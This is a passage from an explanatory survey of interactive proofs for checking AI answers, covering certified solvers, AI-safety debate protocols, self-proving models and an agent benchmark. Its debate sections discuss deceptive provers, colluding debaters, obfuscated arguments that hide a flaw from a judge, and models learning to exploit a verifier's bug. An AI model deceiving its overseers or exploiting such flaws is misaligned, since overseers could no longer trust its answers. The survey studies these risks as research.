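PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, which is usually much slower than blic's C++, and the certificates are in a bulky text format. The slower language could account for much of the difference on any one board, but it would not easily explain why blic's lead in checking time grows from a factor of about 1,100 on 20 squares to about 5,400 on 40. PGBDDQ's checker has to read the whole certificate, while the work of blic's verifier depends on the size of the formula, not the BDDs.

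### Checking a finite machine

*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) extends the method to *model checking*, the problem of deciding whether a finite machine, such as the lift controller, has some property. A model checker can start from the dangerous states, add every state that leads to one of them in a single step, and repeat until it finds no new ones. It stores these sets as BDDs, so it never has to list the states one by one. If the controller's starting state is not in the final set, the doors can never open between floors.

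The prover in iSMC sends the verifier a *trace*, a list of the BDD operations the solver performed and the decisions it made, such as stopping when a step added no new states. The verifier then checks every operation and decision in the trace by questioning the prover about the polynomials, without carrying out the operations itself.

Czerner and colleagues ran iSMC on problems from a 2025 hardware competition and report results for the 53 it finished within 15 minutes. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, and the chance of accepting a false result was at most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in four million. The prover took twice as long as the solver on average. The solver was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that doesn't certify its answers, mainly because iSMC can't yet certify an operation that NuSMV uses to save time.

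The verifier has to read the whole trace, which can be exponentially long. If the lift controller contains a 200-bit counter that must run through all its values before the doors open, each step backwards may add only one counter value. The trace would then need about 2²⁰⁰ steps. For such machines, iSMC loses the theorem's guarantee that the verifier finishes in polynomial time. The midpoint trick would keep the trace short, but Czerner and colleagues note that it makes the solver much less efficient. In the tests, the verifier took almost as long as the prover on some long traces with small BDDs.

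A second limitation is that the prover has to keep every BDD until the end, because the solver builds them from the inputs up while the protocol starts from the final answer and works back. To save memory, iSMC has a second version of the protocol that runs in the solver's order. It used about a sixteenth as much memory on average as a version built directly on blic. But in this version the verifier reveals its random values before the prover has committed to the polynomials they test, which is safe only if the prover forgets each question before it gets the next. That may be a reasonable assumption for a published program that might contain bugs, but not for a language model that remembers the conversation and may be deceptive.

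### Certifying SAT solvers

The manager would probably use a SAT solver, a program that finds satisfying assignments or shows that there are none, rather than blic or a model checker. Modern SAT solvers don't use BDDs. When they find that a formula has no solution, they write a certificate listing the steps of the proof. In extreme cases, these certificates have reached hundreds of terabytes.

Many of these arguments are built on a rule called *resolution*. If (x or y) and (not x or z) are both true, then (y or z) is true, because x is either false or true. If repeated use of this rule produces an empty clause, the original formula has no solution. The Davis–Putnam procedure, published in 1960, applies the rule in every possible way to one variable, removes that variable, and repeats with the next.

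Czerner and colleagues gave this procedure an interactive protocol, which required a new way of turning formulas into polynomials. They write x as 1 − x, "not x" as x³, "or" as multiplication and "and" as addition. The result is 0 where the formula is true and positive where it is false. The formula above becomes

(1 − x)(1 − y) + x³(1 − z).

The clause with x affects only the constant term and the coefficient of x, while the clause with "not x" affects only the coefficient of x³. If "not x" were written as plain x, both clauses would affect the coefficient of x. Keeping them separate lets the verifier imitate resolution with arithmetic by replacing a₃x³ + a₁x + a₀ with −a₃a₁ + a₁ + a₀, which here gives (1 − y)(1 − z), the polynomial for "y or z". The verifier can do the same calculation after setting y and z to random numbers, so it can test each step without reading the clauses, which may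 number in the billions.

The interactive prover icdp solved 79 of 108 test formulas within 20 minutes, including some with more than 50 variables. Checking all 79 interactively took about a ten-thousandth of the time needed to check written Davis–Putnam proofs. But Davis–Putnam is an old and slow method, and the modern solver kissat did the prover's work about 100,000 times faster than icdp. On these formulas, checking one of kissat's written certificates took at most 347 milliseconds. The interactive verifier took at most 0.2 milliseconds, but the time saved hardly justifies using a prover so much slower.

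*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes ResCertify, which works with any resolution proof, however the solver found it. The prover encodes the whole proof in three polynomials, one for the clauses and two for where each clause came from. The verifier asks for the value of each polynomial at a random point and uses a sum-check-like protocol to test that every step is valid. In tests on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables, the prover finished within an hour on all but 16. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about a thousand times faster than tracecheck, a program that reads the whole proof, but the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver picosat had taken to find the proof. If the trend in message size continued, a one-terabyte proof would need about 50 kilobytes of messages, though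 Czerner and colleagues call this extrapolation speculative.

Picosat and tracecheck are no longer among the best tools, and ResCertify can't yet handle DRAT, the certificate format that most modern solvers use. Resolution itself is also limited. For formulas like the one with 41 shifts and 40 nurses, the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of nurses, so checking such proofs faster would not help a model prove that these formulas have no solution, even when that is obvious.

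ResCertify also needs more than one ordinary prover. The verifier never sees the three polynomials, so it has to check that the answers come from polynomials fixed in advance rather than made up to suit each question. The protocol does this by comparing answers from two provers that can't communicate, or by using a single prover that forgets earlier questions. The current program omits this test and trusts the prover to have fixed the polynomials. Because the verifier can't tell whether two provers are isolated, Czerner and colleagues recommend such protocols for protection against faults, not attacks. The two provers could be copies of the same language model, since the definition lets them agree on a strategy beforehand, but whoever runs the copies would have to keep them from exchanging messages during the proof.

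## When the test of correctness is human judgement

Suppose the hospital manager adds one more rule: the head nurse must consider the rota fair. The nurse can look at any finished rota and say yes or no, but has never written down a definition of fair and probably couldn't. Much of what people ask of language models is like this. A contract or a research summary is good only if a competent reader would judge it so, and a verifier can ask that reader but has no program that computes the reader's judgement.

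Complexity theorists would model the head nurse as an oracle in Fortnow and Sipser's sense, a black box that anyone in the protocol may consult. The model idealizes human judgement, because in its simplest form the oracle answers every question and never changes its answers. The sum-check protocol no longer works even with this idealized oracle.

### Why polynomials no longer help

In the last step of the sum-check protocol, the verifier evaluates the formula's polynomial at random field elements. With the new rule, part of that polynomial has to represent the head nurse's judgement. The verifier might need his verdict on a rota in which "Anna works on Monday" equals 5 and "Ben works on Monday" equals 7, but no such rota exists for him to judge.

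We could try to work out the missing value from his verdicts on real rotas. Take just these two variables, and let a, b, c and d be his verdicts (0 or 1) on the rotas 00, 01, 10 and 11. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with all four, and its value at (5, 7) is

24a − 28b − 30c + 35d.

Every verdict affects the result, so the verifier has to ask for all four. With 3,600 variables, it would have to ask for 2³⁶⁰⁰ verdicts. It could get the result from the prover instead, but then nothing would ensure that the prover's polynomials match the head nurse's real opinions.

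A cleverer protocol can't avoid this in general. Suppose the head nurse would reject every rota, and an honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least 2/3. Suppose the verifier asks the head nurse at most a million questions. There are 2³⁶⁰⁰ possible rotas, so for at least one of them, the chance that the verifier asks about it is at most a million divided by 2³⁶⁰⁰. Now suppose a colleague replaces the head nurse and gives the same answers, except that she approves that one rota. The claim that no rota is acceptable is now false. But if the prover sends the same replies as before, the conversation changes only if the verifier asks about that rota. The verifier therefore still accepts with probability almost 2/3, but soundness allows at most 1/3.

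A program with polynomial memory can answer the question by asking about each rota in turn, so the problem is in PSPACE if the program, like the verifier, can consult the oracle. We can handle the possible verifiers one at a time and so build a single oracle with which they all fail.

Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that almost any oracle separates IP from PSPACE. If coin flips decide each of the oracle's answers, the two classes differ with probability 1. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) cite this result to explain why they don't rely on a single prover. Human judgement is far from random, so the result leaves open that some regularity in how people judge could make the theorem hold. A proof would have to identify that regularity and use it.

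### Must a useful theorem relativise?

A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has a rule of thumb based on this property, which *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes as "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize".

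The team limits the rule to messy cases in which something like a person does the verifying, and accepts that other techniques are available when a program can do it. Without that limit, the rule would exclude a proof that a lift's doors never open between floors, which is clearly relevant to safety. The team also calls the rule only a heuristic, partly because it has no exact definition of a "non-relativising result". Someone may find a use for a theorem that breaks the rule, and the team would welcome that, since non-relativising methods are often stronger.

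Relativising also isn't enough to make a result useful. The oracle represents things that people can judge but can't explain. Models may also recognise things they can't explain, and a single oracle that everyone can consult doesn't capture that.

### Two provers who disagree

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and only one can win. The judge is the verifier, who now has two provers, usually named Alice and Bob. Alice makes a claim, and Bob tries to refute it.

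Debate reaches all of PSPACE with any oracle, and the proof is much shorter than Shamir's. It works like the game with 100 switches, except that the head nurse decides the winner from the final settings. Alice claims that the first player can force a win. She chooses the settings for the "there exists" variables, Bob chooses those for the "for all" variables, and the judge then asks the head nurse who won. If Alice's claim is true, she has a winning strategy by definition, and otherwise Bob has one. The side that is right can therefore always win, and the judge needs no polynomials or coins.

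The same idea works for any program that uses polynomial memory and consults the oracle as it runs. Alice and Bob play the midpoint game described earlier for QBFs. Alice names the midpoints and Bob picks which half to dispute. Unlike a lone verifier, Bob can tell which half is false. The judge checks only the last step, which takes at most one question to the oracle. The same kind of tree search used for interactive proofs shows that debate can't decide any problem outside PSPACE.

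Debate offers less protection than an interactive proof, because it is sound only if Alice has a competent opponent who wants to win. If Bob wants her false claim to succeed, he can choose the true half every time, and the judge will find nothing wrong.

### Keeping provers apart

A verifier can check more with two provers if it questions them separately. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved around 1990 that two provers who can't communicate can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in NEXP. This class contains the problems whose yes-answers have exponentially long certificates that a program can check in exponential time. Their proof uses polynomials, and it too fails with a random oracle.

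Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a version for opposed provers, called *cross-examination*, that works with any oracle. The judge or an opponent can put each question to a fresh copy of a debater that hasn't heard the other questions. Suppose Alice claims that an exponentially long certificate exists. Her copies can't coordinate their answers, so they commit her to one fixed text. Bob then names a place where the text contains an error, and the judge asks fresh copies for the few symbols around it.

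| Provers | With a written formula | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| One | PSPACE | Can fall short of PSPACE |
| Two on the same side, kept apart | NEXP | Can fall short of NEXP |
| Two opposed | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Two opposed, with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |

Cross-examination is hard to arrange with human witnesses but easy with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that one can run several copies of a model, or delete the earlier messages before asking the next question.

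### Debate between models with limited time

In the debates described so far, the honest debater may need exponential time, which no real model has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced *doubly efficient debate*, which requires the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. Their example is a long legal contract, where small details matter: a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. A lawyer could check the contract by reading every passage, but nobody can pay for that each time a model needs feedback in training.

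Their protocols check a procedure that everyone knows, such as a list of instructions for reviewing the contract. Suppose the procedure takes T steps, uses S units of memory and makes oracle queries of length l. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed answers, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
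| Varying answers, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The first protocol, the midpoint debate, takes about log T rounds, and the judge reads a configuration of size S in each. In the second, cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of the procedure and Bob names one step he says is wrong. For a million steps, Bob's objection is a number of about 20 bits. Cross-examination saves so much time because the judge reads and checks only the step Bob names.

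The third protocol allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and she gives instructions to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her figure. If he doesn't object, the two debaters make a random draw to decide whether this run of the procedure treats the study as flawed. Each names a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then they add the two and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as either number was, so neither debater can rig the draw.

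K measures how fragile the procedure is. If the share of people who say yes changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. An average over many answers barely changes when a few of them shift slightly. But if the procedure computes whether the number of yes-answers is odd, a tiny error on each question can make the result worthless. K can be as large as T, and the protocol needs fewer judgements than the procedure only if K is well below the square root of T.

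The number of human judgements is constant but large. The written protocol polls 192d² log 100 people, where d is 150K rounded up. Even with K = 1 that is about 20 million judgements, because the poll has to detect errors of 1/600 in Alice's figure. People writing proofs of this kind seldom try to make the constants small, and a version that the team checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different ones. The theorem describes how the work grows with the length of the procedure, and a hospital or law firm would need much smaller constants before it could use the protocol.

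A model can also propose the procedure. Alice then submits a plan with an argument for it, and the instructions become "check every step of this argument, then carry out the plan". The figures in the table stay the same for a debater who already has the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend people to answer only the judge's questions during training, while the debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say. Once the models are in use, people answer no questions, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

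All these protocols assume that the debaters predict human judgement accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate them. The protocols also assume that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. But a very capable model might reach a right answer by a route that can't be written out as such an argument, or only as one of exponential length.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

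Alice can shorten an enormous argument by splitting her claim into a few smaller ones and letting Bob pick the one to dispute, as in the midpoint debate. This works if Bob can tell which part is false. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that Bob may know the whole claim is false without knowing which part is, a difficulty now called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers as doubly efficient debate, illustrates the problem with Barnes's example of prime numbers.

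Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were, 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051. The remainder is 2,274, so Bob knows that she is wrong. Alice argues that no number from 2 to 89 divides 8,051, which would prove it prime, and splits this into one claim about 2 to 45 and another about 46 to 89. Bob can't tell from the remainder which claim is false, but he can try every divisor of such a small number and find 83. If the number had 617 digits and were the product of two primes of similar size, he could still compute the remainder in a moment, but no known method on an ordinary computer would find a factor in a reasonable time. He would have to guess which claim was false at each split, and guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

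Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, and she doesn't need to. The judge sees a tidy argument and sees Bob repeatedly fail to find anything wrong with it. In this case Bob could present the remainder as his own argument, but for other questions he may have no such argument. The judge also can't solve the problem by distrusting every long argument, because then an honest Alice with a long argument would lose.

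*Prover-estimator debate* has Bob give each part a probability of being true, instead of choosing a false part. Alice then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Suppose she splits the possible divisors into 100 ranges, only one of which contains a factor. Bob can give a probability of 99 per cent to each claim that a range contains no factor. Alice can't show that any of these probabilities is badly wrong, because she doesn't know which range contains the factor. The proof relies on *computational indistinguishability*, so Bob's probabilities don't have to be right, provided that no debater with feasible computing power can tell them from the right ones.

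The guarantee also assumes *stability*, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the parts must not change the conclusion. Alice's argument about divisors is not stable. Her number is prime only if all 100 claims are true, and independent doubts of 1 per cent about each would leave only a 37 per cent chance that they all are. An honest Alice therefore has to find an argument whose conclusion would survive a few mistakes. Such an argument may not exist, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

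### How often the judge has to answer

Debate would be of little use if judging each one took a month. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge must read from the debate and the original question combined. Suppose Alice claims a certain output for a circuit of s logic gates. She writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

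They then apply the same method to the judge's own work. Any problem in PSPACE has a debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide. After that debate, Alice writes out the judge's whole computation and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge therefore needs to read only a constant multiple of log n bits for a question of length n. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Each bit's value can determine which of two positions the judge reads next, so a judge who reads k bits per debate reads fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates, and these must include all n bits of the question.

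Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 readings, however hard the problem is. That seems optimistic, since 20 is the minimum, and their formula gives 63 if the judge's original computation used n³ gates. 63 is still very few, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose reasoning is a known circuit. The researchers list limited debaters and questions about human values as open problems.

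*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers the case those assumptions leave out. Suppose a claim about statistics counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't have to know which, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding one she is wrong about. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her argument, and Bob's chance of finding an error may be as low as one in 50. The rules then let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

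The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. For each way of combining sub-claims, Bob can compute the best probabilities for picking among them, which give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. In the example ρ is about 4. If the conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99. When Alice has to defend the chosen sub-claim by splitting it in turn, and so on for d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this bound is one in 1,024. About 4,700 runs, each ending in one question to the judge, would expose a false claim 99 times in 100. The full tree has 99⁵ claims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion.

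Li and colleagues also improve the guarantee. Prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on what Alice does. In the new protocol, honest play is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to solve every sub-problem she introduces and find an argument that is not too sensitive.

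They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The argument resembles the one about the head nurse and his colleague. If Bob and the judge look at far fewer than ρᵈ claims at the bottom of the tree, someone could reverse the conclusion by changing a set of answers that they will probably never look at.

This is compatible with the constant number of questions in doubly efficient debate because the two results count different things. Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, so their minimum includes Bob's own predictions of what the judge would say. If Bob went through all 9.5 billion claims himself and showed the judge one mistake, the judge would answer only one question. But Bob would need to do an enormous amount of work and predict the judge's answers well. If he can't or won't do that, random sampling shifts some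 of the work back to the judge.

### Returning to one prover

Chen and colleagues try to do without Bob. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this can't work for every procedure. If a procedure's result depends on every answer from a random oracle being right, a verifier facing a single prover has to check them all. So Chen and colleagues look for procedures whose results depend less on any single answer.

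They describe the procedure as a circuit in which some gates query the oracle. The procedure is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a procedure asks people 10,000 questions and tolerates errors in up to 5 per cent of the answers. The simplest protocol then works as follows.

1. The prover carries out the procedure, lists every question with its answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list. It can later reveal any entry and show that the entry matches the fingerprint, but it can't feasibly change the list.
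2. The prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint, that the procedure would have asked exactly these questions given these answers, and that it would have ended in "yes". An existing protocol by Joe Kilian does this without the verifier reading the list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, here 40, and puts those questions to real people.

If more than 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of them is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. With 270 questions instead of 40, that probability is below one in a million. If at most 5 per cent are wrong, the output is still right. The verifier never needs a person's opinion at a point such as (5, 7). Algebraic methods check only the written part of the procedure. The people's answers are data, which the verifier tests by sampling.

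| Version | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known in advance | any prover | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers | any prover | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, with fingerprints | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | 1 | log n |

Here D is the depth of the circuit, d is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers, and the first two versions have a soundness error of 2^(−σ). The table leaves out constants and, in the first two rows, logarithmic factors. Those two versions don't rely on the fingerprint being hard to forge, so they remain sound against provers with unlimited computing power. In exchange, the verifier must do more computation, which grows in proportion to ε times the number of questions in the whole procedure.

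The last row uses arithmetisation again, for oracles whose answers come from a low-degree polynomial. The verifier may ask for the polynomial's value at any field element, and the head nurse can't provide such values. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database such as the web as the oracle, since any table of zeros and ones extends to a polynomial like the one for the head nurse's four verdicts. But the value at a random point depends on every entry in the table, so someone the verifier trusts would have to process the whole database to supply it.

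Robustness is also a demanding requirement. Chen and colleagues borrow the example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. With 10,000 passages, one bad passage makes the whole contract bad, so ε has to be below 1/10,000 and the protocol would need more than 20,000 questions, which would take longer than reading the contract. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust, but it doesn't help here because, if five lawyers judge each passage, the prover only has to misreport three of the 50,000 answers to hide a bad one. The protocol suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, such as a survey of the literature on caffeine.

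### The dispute over debate

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. The last assumption worries them most because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a dependence the original proposal acknowledged. The conference summary of *How to Avoid Debate* makes the same argument for a general audience. A protocol with one prover doesn't need these assumptions, because it is sound whatever strategy the prover uses.

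Defenders of debate can use the theorems to answer part of this. In doubly efficient debate, the honest side wins in polynomial time against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so the two sides don't need equal ability. The honest side only has to be able enough to carry out its strategy. Nobody has to pick out a truthful model beforehand either. Bob earns his reward by exposing errors, and if honest play is the best strategy for both sides, successful training should produce it. Debate has a clear advantage in the contract case, since Bob can read all 10,000 passages and point to the misplaced comma, and the lawyer only has to look at one passage.

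But the theorems don't show that training will find the best strategy or keep two models from cooperating. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot, so that Bob overlooks the errors Alice makes. The single-prover protocol avoids these risks, which seems a good reason to prefer it where a procedure is robust.

The two approaches are closer than the title *How to Avoid Debate* suggests. Once Bob can't find flaws himself, debate also needs arguments that survive a few errors, and Li and colleagues note that a single step with robustness ε has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. They conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box model in some way. IP = PSPACE shows how much a verifier gains from having more than black-box access, but they think it implausible that anyone could have such access to human judgement, because that would require being able to "read the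 code" behind it.

Both approaches also depend on knowing what to ask people. The single-prover protocols start from a procedure that the verifier could carry out with enough time, and Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can describe one. The head nurse can say whether a rota looks fair to him today. If the manager asks for the rota that will keep the most nurses from resigning over the next five years, the head nurse may have no procedure to offer and no reliable opinion.

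## Language models as provers before an exact verifier

If the hospital manager drops the rule about fairness, her question can again be written as a formula, and the verifier can be a fixed program with a proved soundness error. This exact verifier protects her from false claims, but it helps her only if the model can also prove true ones to it. Researchers have trained a small model to prove its own answers, and have given large commercial models the protocols and left them to write the prover's software.

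### Average accuracy and a guarantee for each answer

Developers usually report a model's accuracy as the share of test questions it answers correctly. If a model gets 998 out of 1,000 right and the manager's questions resemble the test, she can expect about two wrong answers in every thousand, but she can't tell from the figure which answers are wrong. The figure may also be far too high for her hospital if the test used wards of ten nurses and hers have forty.

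Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, separate what a model gets right from what it can prove. They assume that each question x has one right answer, that questions come from some distribution μ, and that V is an exact verifier with soundness error s. They then define two probabilities for a model that receives a random question from μ and gives an answer y:

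- *Correctness* is the probability that y is the right answer.
- *Verifiability* is the probability that the model gives y and then convinces V to accept it.

A model is *β-Self-Proving* if its verifiability is at least β. Both probabilities are averages over questions, so they can change when the questions change. Soundness, however, holds for every question and every wrong answer.

Since V accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, a β-Self-Proving model answers correctly with probability at least β − s. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can answer correctly without being able to prove its answer to V.

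The difference between accuracy and verifiability matters most when a model is given unfamiliar questions. Its accuracy might fall from 99 per cent to 60 without the manager noticing, since wrong answers can look just like right ones. If its verifiability falls, she sees more rejections and gets fewer usable answers, but each wrong answer still passes with probability at most s.

### Two ways to train a prover

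A language model writes text in small pieces called *tokens*. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of each possible next token. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same work, analyses two methods of adjusting the parameters.

*Transcript Learning* starts from examples of conversations that the verifier accepted. An honest prover can supply them if it runs fast enough, as in a doubly efficient protocol. Say the answer and the prover's messages in one example contain k tokens. Let αₛ be the probability that the model would write the s-th of these, given everything before it. The probability that it would write all of them is the product of the α's, and each training step changes the parameters θ in the direction that increases this product fastest:

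θ ← θ + λ(α₁α₂ ··· αₖ)(∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + ... + ∇log αₖ).

Here λ is a small step size, and ∇log αₛ, the gradient, points in the direction that raises log αₛ fastest. The formula follows from the rule for differentiating a product. If the verifier asks questions, the product also includes the probability of each question in the example. The product can be very small at first. With 20 tokens of probability 1/2 each, it is about one in a million, so the parameters hardly move. Ordinary training on example text leaves this factor out.

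In the 2024 paper, Amit and colleagues prove that the expected verifiability reaches at least 1 − ε after

N ≥ 4C²B²L²/ε²

examples. C is the largest number of tokens the prover sends in a conversation, B bounds the size of a good set of parameters, and L bounds how fast the log-probabilities change with the parameters. Halving the length of the prover's messages therefore cuts the number of examples the theorem requires to a quarter.

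The proof needs strong assumptions. The probability of reproducing an example must be a concave function of the parameters, which roughly means it has no lower peaks where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't generally have this property. The theorem as stated in 2024 also assumes that some set of parameters almost always reproduces the example conversation exactly, including the verifier's questions. In the sum-check protocol, two conversations almost never contain the same random field elements, so no prover could meet this condition. The theorem fits proofs in which the verifier asks nothing, or asks questions the prover can predict.

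*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* needs no examples. The model answers a question, holds a conversation with a copy of the verifier, and learns only if the verifier accepts:

θ ← θ + λ(∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + ... + ∇log αₖ) after an acceptance, and no change after a rejection.

The product of probabilities is no longer needed because the model now generates the conversations itself, so likelier ones already appear more often. But a model whose proofs never pass learns nothing, and one that succeeds once in a million conversations learns extremely slowly. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest using Transcript Learning until the model sometimes succeeds, then switching to verifier feedback. In 2024 they proved that learning from verifier feedback follows the gradient of verifiability on average, but left open whether it converges.

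No amount of training against an exact verifier can teach the model to get a wrong answer accepted with probability above s. Training could still teach the model to exploit a mistake in the verifier's program.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tried Transcript Learning on the *greatest common divisor*, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 612 and 264 it is 12. A proof consists of two whole numbers, here 7 and −3, for which

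7 × 264 − 3 × 612 = 12.

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 12 divides both 612 and 264. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 12, so it can't be larger than 12. If the model's answer were 6, no whole-number combination of 264 and 612 would equal 6, because every such combination is a multiple of 12. The soundness error is zero, and the proof fits in one message.

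The team trained a transformer with about six million parameters, tiny by current standards, on about a million pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They then tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The 2024 paper gives these results:

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

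In the last row, the model wrote out steps of Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor before giving its proof, and the verifier received only the proof. More steps in the training examples led to more successful proofs. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than any training example contained, so they had not just learned to copy the algorithm up to that number of steps.

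Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, but a user would know that every accepted answer was right. Most of the rejected answers were also right, so a user could not take rejection to mean that an answer was wrong. With plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 397 of the 1,000 answers, of which 385 were right. With intermediate steps, it rejected 33, of which 19 were right.

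Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor almost instantly, so this verifier didn't need a prover. The experiment shows that a model can learn to attach a certificate to its answer when plenty of examples exist. It doesn't test a conversation with random questions, or a problem that the verifier couldn't solve alone.

### A session in Merlin-Bench

The Merlin-Bench tests by Shu and colleagues evaluate *agents*, each consisting of a language model and a *harness*, a program that lets the model run code and work with files. Of the 100 cases, 36 require a certificate, 24 use existing tools for formal proof, and 40 require the agent to carry out an interactive proof.

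For each session, a control program generates a fresh instance from a random seed and starts the verifier, named Arthur, as a service on the local machine. The agent receives a folder with the instance, a problem description, the message format and a small program for sending messages. It must then work out a method, write the prover's software, and answer Arthur's questions in the right order. Arthur's final verdict must arrive within 600 seconds of Arthur starting. The agent gets one attempt, and a separate audit of the conversation must also find that it followed the rules.

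The 40 interactive cases come from six families:

| Family | What the agent has to prove | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|
| Graph non-isomorphism | Two graphs are not isomorphic | 2⁻²⁴ |
| Sum-check | A polynomial has a certain sum over all 0/1 inputs | below 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| Circuit evaluation | A layered circuit has a certain output | below 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| Image size | A Boolean circuit has at least a certain number of different outputs | below 2⁻²³ |
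| Shamir-style QBF | A quantified Boolean formula is true | below 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| Hamiltonicity | A graph has a closed route that visits every point once | 2⁻²⁴ |

The protocol for circuits is by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. For image size, the agent must pass at least 64 of 128 random tests. An honest prover falls short of 64 by bad luck with probability below 10⁻¹⁰, and it never fails in the other five families. A rejection is therefore almost certainly the agent's fault.

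Two of the families don't need the full power of interactive proofs. A closed route through a graph is already a certificate, and an agent can find a circuit's output by computing each gate in turn. In both, the protocol makes the agent do more than the claim requires, which tests whether it can follow instructions exactly.

### Scores

Shu and colleagues tested ten models, one of them with two harnesses. The table gives the number of cases each agent passed.

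| Model | Harness | Interactive (40) | Certificates (36) | Formal tools (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| Claude 5 Opus | Claude Code | 18 | 24 | 17 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | Claude Code | 13 | 21 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek Harness | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 9 | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex | 9 | 19 | 7 |
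| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 9 | 17 | 6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Codex | 8 | 18 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Codex | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 3 | 16 | 3 |

The best agent completed 60 per cent of the interactive proofs, and most completed fewer than a third. Scores varied much more than they did for certificates, where the weakest agents passed 16 of 36. Kimi K3 found as many certificates as GPT-5.6 Luna but completed 3 interactive proofs, while Luna completed 10.

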